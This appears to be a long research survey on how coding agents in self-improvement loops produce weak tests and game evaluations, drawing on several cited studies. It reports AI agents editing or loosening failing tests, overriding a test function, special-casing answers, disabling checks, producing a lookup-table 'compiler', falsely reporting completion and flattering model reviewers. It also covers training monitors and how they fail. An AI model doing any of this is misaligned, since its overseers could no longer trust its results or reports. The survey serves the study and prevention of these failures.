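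The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, met all the requirements on 44% of the test-writing tasks. Models passed the stub check about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they met the essential rubric items. The stub check is easier to pass because a test can detect an empty date parser and still miss one that confuses the day with the month. The stronger models also tended to write fewer tests, so a builder can't judge a test suite by its size.

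### Mocks

A mock is a stand-in for something that code depends on, such as a database, a web service or the file system. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, because the test doesn't have to contact the real thing. But a mock returns whatever the test's author set it to return, so the test is only as good as the author's knowledge of the real thing.

Suppose the date parser has to look up each office's date order in a settings service. The agent writes this code and test:

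```python
def parse_for_office(text, settings):
    day_first = settings.date_order() == "day first"
    return parse(text, day_first)

def test_london_office():
    settings = Mock()
    settings.date_order.return_value = "day first"
    assert parse_for_office("03/04/2024", settings) == date(2024, 4, 3)
```

The test passes, but the real service returns "DMY", not "day first", so in use the parser would put the month first for every office, including London. A test that called the real service would have failed.

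In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) looked for mocks in more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes to a project's code) made in 2025 across 2,168 software projects. Coding agents wrote or co-wrote 48,563 of the commits. Of these, 23% changed test files, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that changed test files, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest.

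Part of this difference could reflect the kinds of projects that use agents heavily. In projects with more agent activity, the figures were closer, at 36% and 28%. The comparison also depends on how commits were labeled. Hora and Robbes identified agents by the names of a commit's authors and co-authors, so they counted unlabeled agent work as human.

Hora and Robbes looked for mocks by searching test code for new names that contain words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". When they checked 100 of the commits this search found, 94 did add mocks, so the count is fairly reliable. But they didn't measure whether the mocks were necessary or whether the tests missed bugs because of them, so the study can't answer the question in its title, whether agents use too many mocks. They suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically and worse at checking how real components work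 together. That is plausible, and it would matter in a loop that rewards an agent for getting tests to pass.

### Agents' suites and people's suites

This does not mean that agents write worse tests than people. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) compared agent-written and human-written tests on 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust. They removed each project's human-written tests and had three coding agents write new ones: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor with Grok 4.6.

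They planted up to 120 small bugs in each project and calculated these mutation scores:

| Project size | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 lines | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 lines | 81.7% | 78.6% | 73.1% | 61.6% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 lines | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| All projects | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |

The agents did better than people overall, but their lead shrank on larger projects, where Codex fell slightly behind. Many self-improvement loops would have to work on programs larger than any in this comparison.

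Pasternak and colleagues also replaced every function with a stub and measured what share of tests still passed. The rates were 13.5% for tests written by Claude Code, 12.3% for Cursor, 8.1% for Codex and 10.7% for people. Such empty tests are therefore about as common in human-written suites as in agent-written ones, at least in open-source projects.

Claude Code led partly because it wrote more tests, averaging 503 for each of the largest projects, compared with 58 for Codex. Each of its tests covered 2.2 lines of code, compared with 8.5 for human tests and 11.6 for Codex's. The extra tests may not bother a builder who cares only about finding faults, but Claude Code also took 8.5 times as long as Codex to detect each fault.

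The comparison measured how well agents test code when testing is their only task. They were not allowed to change the production code, which was already finished, and no score for their own code depended on the tests. In a self-improvement loop, the agent has usually written the code as well, and strict tests lower its score. The results show that weak tests are not inevitable, but not how strong an agent's tests will be in a loop.

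Nor does a high mutation score rule out tests that defend a bug already in the code.

### Tests that copy bugs

When an agent writes tests after the code, the easiest way to find an expected answer is to run the code. For the date parser, the agent might enter "03/04/2024", see 4 March, and write:

```python
assert parse("03/04/2024") == date(2024, 3, 4)
```

In the earlier examples, the code and tests agreed because the model made the same assumption in both. Here the agent just turns the program's output into the requirement, which it can do without assuming anything about date order. A later candidate that reads the date correctly for London will then fail.

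Recording a program's current behaviour is a normal way to detect unintended changes. It becomes misleading only when the loop uses those records as evidence that the behaviour was correct.

Pasternak and colleagues found a clear case in geometer, a Python geometry library. The code calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². Codex noticed the mistake and described it in its written reasoning, but the finished suite contained this line:

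```python
assert CircularCurve(radius=2).area == pytest.approx(8 * np.pi)
```

The right answer is 4π. All 104 tests in the suite passed, and anyone who later fixed the formula would break one of them.

Pasternak and colleagues examined the records of 675 Codex runs, three for each of 225 projects. In 75 runs (11.1%), the final test suite kept at least one faulty expectation. The faults included known errors written into tests, accidental results from malformed input accepted as correct, and assertions loosened until they no longer checked the intended behaviour. The 11.1% is a share of runs, not of tests, and it covers only one model in one agent system.

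In 376 runs (55.7%), Codex never tried to measure which parts of the code its tests reached. It ran the tests, repaired the failures, and stopped when everything passed. In one run, the number of failures went from 16 to 3 to 1 to 0. Pass/fail results can't reveal a test that passes for the wrong reason.

Better instructions may help. Pasternak and colleagues wrote a prompt that told Codex to work out expected results from a specification or an independent calculation, and not to change them merely to match the output. The prompt also required it to measure coverage. On 41 projects, the average mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6%. The mutation score can't detect copied bugs, so this result doesn't show whether the suites contained fewer of them.

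### Tests changed after they fail

Another of the Codex runs shows how an agent can weaken a test in response to a failure. The project was pyflwdir, a Python library that works with river data. Its code included a check that was meant to raise a ValueError, with a helpful message, if certain inputs were missing. Codex wrote a test for this, but the program got past the check and crashed later with a TypeError, when it tried to subtract missing values. Codex changed the test:

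```python
# First version
with pytest.raises(ValueError):
    flw.river_depth(q, width)

# Final version
with pytest.raises(TypeError):
    flw.river_depth(q, width)
```

The first version had found a real fault. The final version requires the fault to remain.

An agent can also delete the failing test, mark it to be skipped, or replace the program that runs the tests. If the loop trains the model's weights, training can make this behavior common even if it was rare at first.

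One training experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. It did not mention that if the model's answer also defined a function with that name, the new function would replace the real one. The model could therefore pass with an answer like this:

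```python
class Solution:
    def find_median(self, a, b):
        return 0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

The experimenters also ran every solution on a full set of ground-truth tests, which the model could not replace. They counted an answer as reward hacking only if it passed the model's own run_tests and failed the ground-truth tests. This excludes correct answers that included an unnecessary test function.

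| Model | Reward hacking when evaluated with the loophole |
|---|---|
| Before training | About 0% |
| Trained without the loophole | About 0% |
| Trained with the loophole | 79% |

Before training, the model replaced the tests, or tried to, in only 0.09% of its answers. Training used 256 answers per step, so at that rate an attempt would appear about once every four steps. A properly formatted answer earned 3.5 points if it was correct and 0.5 if it was wrong, but an answer that replaced the tests earned 3.5 either way. The rare attempts were enough for the model to learn the trick in every run, within about 80 to 100 steps.

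After training with the loophole, another 14% of answers were correct but still replaced the test function, bringing the total share that replaced it to about 93%. The experimenters varied the function's name during evaluation, so the model had not just memorised "run_tests". Its replacements included functions that checked nothing, functions that printed results without comparing them, and tests whose wrong expected answers matched its own wrong solution. In some runs, correct answers became less common towards the end of training because they no longer earned extra reward.

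### Penalties during training

The experimenters then tried to prevent the hacking with a monitor that checked each answer during training. In one version, a flagged answer lost the 3 points for correctness. In another, the experimenters excluded flagged answers from training.

With the ground-truth tests as the monitor, penalizing flagged answers reduced hacking to about 0%, and ignoring them reduced it to 0.9%. The second method worked slightly less well because the monitor did not flag correct answers that also replaced the test function, so training continued to reward replacing it. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than the one trained without the loophole.

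A builder who already had ground-truth tests could use them as the score in the first place, so the results with weaker monitors are more relevant to a loop without them. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks, the average reward for a hack is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An ordinary wrong answer scores 0.5, so hacking still gets a higher score than failing. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed 3.33 points instead of 3 to remove the advantage. In one of the three runs with such a monitor, the model learned to hack.

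A language model used as the monitor was right only about half the time during training, but it flagged roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts offered some protection against hacking, but the trained models became worse at coding because many legitimate answers were penalised too. When training ignored the flagged answers instead, two of three runs ended in hacking. These comparisons are rough because each setup had only three runs and the results varied widely between them.

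### Tests that contradict the task

The run_tests experiment gave the model an accidental loophole. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini deliberately changed the tests for problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench to contradict the written task, so that an agent cannot pass without breaking the rules. For example, the correct answer to one problem is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written task and not to modify the tests, so a pass counts as cheating and an ideal agent would score zero.

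GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong. When the tests instead contained two contradictory assertions, it passed 54%. On LiveCodeBench problems, which are shorter, it passed only 2.9% when one expected answer was wrong. GPT-5 was a leading model in 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

Zhong and colleagues used a language model to classify how the agents had cheated. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory assertions, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. These included special-casing, in which the code recognises a tested input and returns the expected output, and creating objects that compare as equal to anything.

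Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and left performance on the original tasks largely intact, but it did not stop the other methods of cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on the original tasks. A loop with self-written tests can't easily hide them from the agent that wrote them, but it can make them read-only before the agent starts on the code.

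Instructions also had a large effect on the shorter problems. When tests contained contradictory assertions, a strict prompt telling GPT-5 to stop and explain if a test looked wrong reduced its cheating from 92% to 1%. The effect was much smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one. Other evidence also suggests instructions are an unreliable safeguard. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from the evaluation organisation METR in which a model hacked 80% of the time both with and without the request "Please do not cheat".

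### Rates in system cards and real use

AI companies report some similar measurements in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic (2025) included the evaluation "Claude Code Impossible Tasks" in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and later corrected the figures.

*Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives more recent rates for impossible coding problems:

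| Model | No special instruction | Instruction against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The newer model hacked less often and responded more strongly to the instruction. But these rates cover hacking in general, and test editing may account for only some of the cases. They also come from tasks designed to tempt the model, so they don't measure how often it would weaken a test in ordinary work.

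Rogero cites a study by Transluce, a research organisation, of how coding agents behave with actual users. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to search 8,600 sessions, from a public collection and its own internal work, for "monitor evasion", meaning that the agent weakened or avoided a check on its work without the user's permission. In the public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case, where the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious.

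That figure includes agents that skipped a required review or merged code without approval, as well as agents that disabled tests or loosened assertions, so it is not a rate of test editing either. In one session, an agent considered fixing the type errors in a set of test files but instead added a line to each file that switched off type checking. Its stated reason was to resolve the problem quickly.

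The percentage may also predict other users' rates poorly. One person's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that person set unusually detailed rules for code review. Many other sessions had no tests or reviews to evade. A loop that runs its tests after every change gives an agent far more opportunities to evade them than a typical session does, so its rate could be higher.

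### Correction or weakening?

An agent is sometimes right to change a failed test. If the London office's parser returns 3 April for "03/04/2024" and the test expects 4 March, the test is wrong and the agent should correct it. For an office in New York, the same edit would turn a good test into a bad one. Someone reviewing the edit can't tell which has happened without knowing what the program is supposed to do.

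The studies handle this problem in different ways:

| Study | How it separates bad tests or changes from legitimate ones |
|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | They run the tests on working code and on a stub, and a model judge applies a rubric; they do not judge edits |
| Hora and Robbes | They count added mocks and do not separate useful ones from excessive ones |
| Pasternak and colleagues | They compare final assertions with the agent's reasoning, the source code and known facts, such as the area of a circle |
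| The run_tests experiment | Ground-truth tests show whether a solution is correct regardless of the model's own tests |
| Zhong and colleagues | They forbid test changes, so any edit that leads to a pass counts as cheating |
| Transluce | A model judge considers whether the changed test can still catch the same faults and whether the user approved the change |

The rule in *ImpossibleBench* is simple to apply, but it can count a correction as cheating. If an altered test expects 3 where the task calls for 2, an agent that changes the 3 back to a 2 has repaired the test. It has also disobeyed an instruction, which is what the benchmark measures. A high score is good evidence that an agent ignores limits on what it may change, but weaker evidence that it would make a test suite worse.

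Transluce's rule is better suited to a loop. Under this rule, adding a missing field to a test's sample data counts as a repair if the test can still detect the original fault, but deleting the assertion that failed does not. However, the judge sees only the session record, which may not contain enough of the code to tell whether a change is a repair. Agents often claimed that a failure was unrelated to their changes but seldom checked.

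A builder can compare an old suite with an edited one by running both on programs already known to be right or wrong. A correction lowers the false-fail rate without raising the false-pass rate, whereas weakening raises the false-pass rate. An empty function is a wrong program that takes almost no work to write, so a loop could run the suite on one after every edit. This would catch the test that passes with "return 0", but not the wrong circle formula or the mistaken mock, because an empty function fails both of those tests.

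None of these methods establishes intent. In the run_tests experiment, training alone could have made the trick common, and the model ran with its written reasoning switched off. Some of the behaviour may have come from the model misunderstanding what run_tests did. In a single run with a prompt that explained it, the hacking rate was about 21% instead of 79%.

Written reasoning provides more evidence, but it can be ambiguous. Rogero quotes a finding from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. With the circle formula, Codex had clearly identified the expected answer as wrong. But its instructions prohibited changes to the code and required it to finish with every test passing, so it could not test the area correctly and comply, though it could have left the area out of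 the suite.

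## What do hidden external tests catch that the loop's own tests miss?

A full set of passes looks the same whether the code is right or the tests are weak. To tell the difference, an evaluator can run the finished code on hidden tests, which somebody else wrote and the agent never sees. The usual measure is the gap between two pass rates,

Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(hidden),

where *s*(visible) is the share of visible tests that the code passes and *s*(hidden) is the share of hidden tests that it passes.

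Suppose the London office gives the agent four tests for the date parser, and in these tests 03/04/2024 means 3 April. The agent could submit this:

```python
ANSWERS = {
    "2024-03-05": date(2024, 3, 5),
    "5 March 2024": date(2024, 3, 5),
    "03/04/2024": date(2024, 4, 3),
}

def parse(text):
    if text in ANSWERS:
        return ANSWERS[text]
    raise ValueError("not a date")
```

This lookup table is an example of special-casing. It passes all four tests. It passes the one that expects an error for 30 February because it raises an error for any input it doesn't recognise. On 20 hidden tests with new inputs, it would pass only the two that use impossible dates. The gap would be 90 percentage points (100% − 10%).

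A gap between visible and hidden test scores can appear even when the agent didn't cheat. For example, a parser written in good faith could pass every visible test but fail some hidden ones because it mishandles two-digit years. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the code is good, since a program that fails every test also has no gap.

### From other people's tests to self-written ones

Most experiments on this gap use visible tests that people or a different system wrote for the agent, so their results apply only partly to a loop that writes its own tests.

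When the agent writes its own tests, the gap between visible and hidden test results has the same basic cause but not necessarily the same size. Any finite set of tests leaves some behaviour unchecked, and a loop that keeps the highest scorer will favour code that happens to fit the checks. A parser that passes the office's four visible tests at least gets those inputs right, but tests written by the agent may have wrong expected answers, which would tend to widen the gap. However, an agent that controls its tests has less use for a lookup table, because writing an easier test is less work. Such loops therefore probably have less special-casing but more weak and mistaken tests.

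*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on model-written tests. The study used 449 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. For each one, a language model wrote a patch (a change to the code) and a test based on the report. If the patch failed the test, the model had up to 15 rounds to revise the patch or the test. The researchers then ran the projects' own tests, which had stayed hidden from the model.

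| Model | Stage | Patches that passed the generated test | Share of these that failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 35.9% |

After revision, 22 more of Claude's patches passed the generated tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. In one case, the Django web framework was displaying JSON data with the wrong quotation marks. The generated test checked only one simple value, which the revised patch handled. For data that isn't valid JSON, the patch showed an empty placeholder, but the hidden test required the data to be shown as text.

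Fitting to the test may not be the only reason for the high failure rate. The 22 patches came from tasks where the first patch had failed the generated test, so these were probably harder tasks, where fewer patches would be correct anyway. Hiding the test's code and reporting only whether the patch passed did not solve the problem. Among newly passing Claude patches, 13 of 18 failed the hidden tests in one setup and 8 of 14 in another, with the setups differing in what else the model saw.

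Both models are old, and results depend on the loop's design as well as the model. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared two systems that test patches with their own reproductions of a bug. In SWE-agent, where the model chooses its own next step, 17% to 26% of patches passed the agent's test but failed the real tests. In Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, the figure was 4% to 5%.

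### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification calls for such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

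Nearly all the agents had close to a perfect visible score, whichever model they used, but hidden scores varied much more. Models with higher scores on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, though none had a gap of zero. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had average gaps of about 43 to 48 points under three search methods.

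The gap also grew with task size, measured by the length of the reference program. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeded, and found that it rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. Length is only a loose predictor (R² = 0.21), and the line describes runs with unusually large gaps rather than typical ones. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

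Codex produced the most extreme special-casing when asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and emitted code that printed the stored output.

| Candidate from the same run | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
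| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The search had already produced the real compiler when it found the table, but it selected the table because the table had a higher visible score. Even a small hidden test suite could have shown a builder that this was the wrong choice.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a "reward hacking gap" because the hidden tests add no new requirements. That goes too far, because an honest programmer can fail to meet a clearly stated requirement. When they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't use columns from a join.

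SpecBench also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Some combinations seem hard to program even when the agent can see the tests. SpecBench is therefore better evidence that visible scores are unreliable on large programs than that agents are gaming them.

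### Faster kernels without faster training

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier ICLR 2026 workshop paper by the same group, used measurements of speed and solution quality instead of tests. In 43 tasks, an agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The agent saw how fast the kernel ran in isolation, while the hidden score was the speed of training a whole neural network with the kernel built in. In the other ten tasks, the agent improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. It saw its score on some test cases, and the hidden score used the full set.

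Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each made three attempts at every task, working for 100 steps per attempt. The study counted an attempt as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. Across all settings, this happened in 73.8% of kernel attempts and 46.8% of algorithm attempts.

Those rates probably overstate real exploitation. Some agents did cheat, for example by switching off the calculations that training needs. But if an agent honestly doubles the speed of a kernel that takes up 1% of training time, training becomes only about 0.5% faster, and ordinary variation between measurements could hide that. The study would then label an honest but minor improvement as a hack. In either case, the visible score is misleading for a builder who wants faster training.

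The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a hidden gain by 26.4 points after 10 search steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Some of this increase is expected, because more attempts give every task more chances to show a visible gain.

The study also tried an intervention called retrospection. Without seeing the hidden test results, the model reviewed its changes and scores, judged whether it was exploiting the measure, and carried any warning into its next attempts.

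| When the model reviewed its work | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing at random helped with kernels at 15% but not at 10% or 20%. There is no obvious reason for such a narrow optimum, so the 15% result may be partly luck. Reviewing after each new best score is a more natural rule. It had the lowest rate for kernels but the highest for algorithms, though the algorithm figures come from only ten problems. A builder couldn't rely on either rule, and Zhao and colleagues, who reprint the study, conclude that stronger evaluations are needed as well as self-criticism.

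### When a model judge does better

A hidden suite is not always the best detector. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and a folder containing the visible tests and the program that ran them. The agents could read and edit everything in the folder. Gabor and colleagues held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, as hidden tests. They also had language models judge the finished code, and reviewed by hand any solution that either method flagged.

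On the 145 problems with sound tests, 2.1% of solutions from Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 used outright special-casing, compared with 0.7% from Codex with GPT-5 and none from Gemini CLI. Claude Code more often wrote what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions (20.7%), which work on many inputs without solving the problem. One searched every possibility for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0.

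Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacking, three were heuristic solutions, and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. A search for code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones would overlook some bad solutions, because three of Claude Code's heuristics passed both suites and some special-cased code failed even the visible tests.

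As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution on the sound problems and missed no known hack. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added little to the judge, but they had only 12 confirmed hacks from two agents. They also checked few unflagged solutions, so hacks that escaped every detector would not count as misses.

These findings fit with SpecBench, partly because the hidden tests in the two studies are so different. The ones in *EvilGenie* are a random sample of the same tests that the agent could see. Suppose an honest mistake makes a program fail *K* of a problem's tests. The program passes every visible test only if all *K* are among the hidden ones, and with at most 30% of tests hidden, the probability of this is at most

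0.3^*K*.

The chance that a random split hides every test a mistake affects is 30% for one affected test, 9% for two and under 3% for three. Hidden tests chosen this way will therefore seldom reveal an honest mistake that the visible tests miss, unless the mistake is very narrow. In all four legitimate cases, the code failed just one hidden test. SpecBench's hidden tests instead check combinations of features that no visible test covers, so a program can fail many of them even if it passes every visible test.

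The programs also differ in size. A contest solution is short enough for a judge to read in full, and a table of answers is easy to spot. In a database of 30,000 lines, the fault may be that two parts fail to share information, with no single passage that looks like cheating. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger codebases. SpecBench did not include a judge, so nobody has compared the two methods on programs of that size.

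The studies also measure different things. A judge examines how the code works and may correctly find no cheating in a program that is too slow. A hidden test catches the slowness but can't show whether the agent cheated. The test is the better choice for a loop where all that matters is whether a candidate works.

### A perfect score and no library

Hidden tests can lose their value if the agent can run them while it works, even if it never reads them. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two agents a web page table component written for the React framework and asked for an equivalent in another framework, Angular. It had to be a reusable library that other programmers could build into their own websites. An external suite of 222 tests operated the table in a browser through a demo page.

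Some agents had no access to the suite. Others could run it whenever they liked and saw each test's name and result, but not its code. Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo page actually used the library for four of its functions, such as sorting and selecting rows.

| Access to the 222 tests | Agent's model | Tests passed | Runs with a function missing from the library or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
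| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Could run them; prompt warned against treating them as the goal | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Could run them; prompt warned against treating them as the goal | GPT-5.5 | 161 to 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Could run them; no such warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Could run them; no such warning | GPT-5.5 | 221 to 222 | 3 of 3 |

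The run that scored 161 never used the suite. Of the 11 runs that did, seven put some of the required behaviour directly into the demo page, while the library either lacked that behaviour or had its own version that nothing called. In one run, GPT-5.5 produced a single 1,758-line file with no library, then reported that the work was complete.

Ma and colleagues confirmed that the code was dead by replacing library functions with empty ones. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed after they disabled the library's resizing function. In a Claude run where the demo page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

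Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because the tests were correct and a proper library would have passed all of them. It does count under the looser definition builders tend to use, because the tests could only check the page's behavior, while the request also covered where the code was placed.

The runs without access give rare direct evidence on self-written tests. The agents wrote their own unit tests and stopped by choice, but still missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. One agent considered a browser test but decided that its unit tests covered the logic, and it missed 33. The libraries were real but incomplete, and the external tests caught faults that the agents' own tests had missed.

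This was one task with three runs per combination, too few to estimate how often agents behave this way. But in both sets of runs, the builder would have needed a further check. A browser suite run once at the end would have exposed the incomplete libraries, and the empty-function check would have exposed the unused ones.

### What hidden tests leave out

Hidden tests cover only what their authors thought of. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passes every test in the established suite its developers relied on, which contains more than 900 C programs. It also passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests, but only 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, failing about 50.

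Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted many invalid programs it should have rejected, such as one that gives three values to a function that takes two. The established suite contained only valid programs, so it couldn't reveal this fault. Even an agent that had never seen the suite's 900 programs could have made the same mistake and passed them all. Hiding a test stops an agent from fitting its code to that test, but doesn't extend what the test covers.

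### When the hidden test is wrong

A hidden test can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified is the 500-task subset that remained after the review by 93 developers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in the tests or the task description. Those faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

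| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions |
| The tests check behaviour that the task does not describe | 18.8% | The tests cover three bugs, and the task describes one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later found similar problems in it and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an independent reviewer of the whole set estimates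 that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

These audits are better at finding false fails than false passes. The first looked only at tasks that a model often failed, so it would usually have missed a test that let wrong code through. In the second, tests that check too little were the fault engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Self-written suites have the same bias.

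Faulty tests do more harm as a loop's score than as a final check. The `get_annotation` test would make a good candidate look bad in a final check, but as a score it would reward whichever candidate guessed or remembered the name. *EvilGenie* shows a related effect with visible tests. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers, each of the three agents special-cased between two and four. One problem had many correct answers for the input 1, but its test accepted only (20250126, 1), which an agent could hardly produce without copying it from the test file.

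### How hidden tests leak

Some agents can pass a faulty test because their training data included the answer. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public software projects, whose code and release notes end up in that data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

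Answers can also leak through the working environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

A third kind of leak comes from using the same tests repeatedly. When a loop selects candidates by their hidden-test scores, the winner's score tends to be inflated because the scores are noisy. If the agent also sees its score after each attempt, it can adapt its code to the results, as the agents with the browser suite did. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) therefore treats any test whose result helped to revise a patch as part of the repair process and no longer as unseen validation.

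A builder can deal with this by keeping separate tests for separate purposes. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which one agent rewrites another's code. The agent being rewritten sees only public scores while it works on a task, and the loop chooses between versions by their scores on private data. Over eight days, the loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks not used in selection, because they did not treat the private score as proof of improvement once the loop had selected on it. The final agent beat the original on all four.

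They also measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, using 38 combinations of kernel and neural network from outside the selection tasks. It fell from 21 cases (55%) with the original agent to 12 (32%) with the final one. This is encouraging because the loop never selected for it directly, but the sample is small and comes from one run, and the study doesn't establish which rewrites caused the drop.

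The agent could influence even the private score. One task had a faulty scoring script that crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. The patch was sensible, but it could raise the agent's score on that task without improving its solutions. It cannot explain the gains on the outside benchmarks, because they shared no tasks with the selection suite.

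## Does writing for a model reviewer improve the paper or only the score?

Nobody can run a research paper against a hidden test suite. A loop that revises papers usually takes its score from a model reviewer, so to check whether a revision improved the paper, someone has to ask another reader or compare the paper with its code and data.

Suppose an agent writes a paper about its date parser and reports that the parser correctly read 92 of 100 dates from the London office. A model reviewer objects that one office isn't enough to show that the parser works elsewhere. The agent could test dates from a second office, which would improve the research. It could say that the result covers only London, which would make the paper clearer. It could also call the same result "strong and consistent evidence of robust performance", or invent a figure for a second office.

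A reviewer that sees only the manuscript might give it a higher grade after any of these changes. The confident wording and the invented figure are reviewer flattery, meaning changes to a text that raise a model judge's grade without improving the content. Like other reward hacking, flattery can arise without intent to deceive.

Most loops of this kind follow the same steps:

1. A reviewer model reads the current draft and returns criticisms, usually with a grade.
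2. A writer model receives the draft and the criticisms and edits the text. In some systems it can also change the code and run new experiments.
3. The reviewer grades the new draft.
4. The system chooses which draft to revise next, either the latest one or the one with the best grade so far, and repeats the cycle.

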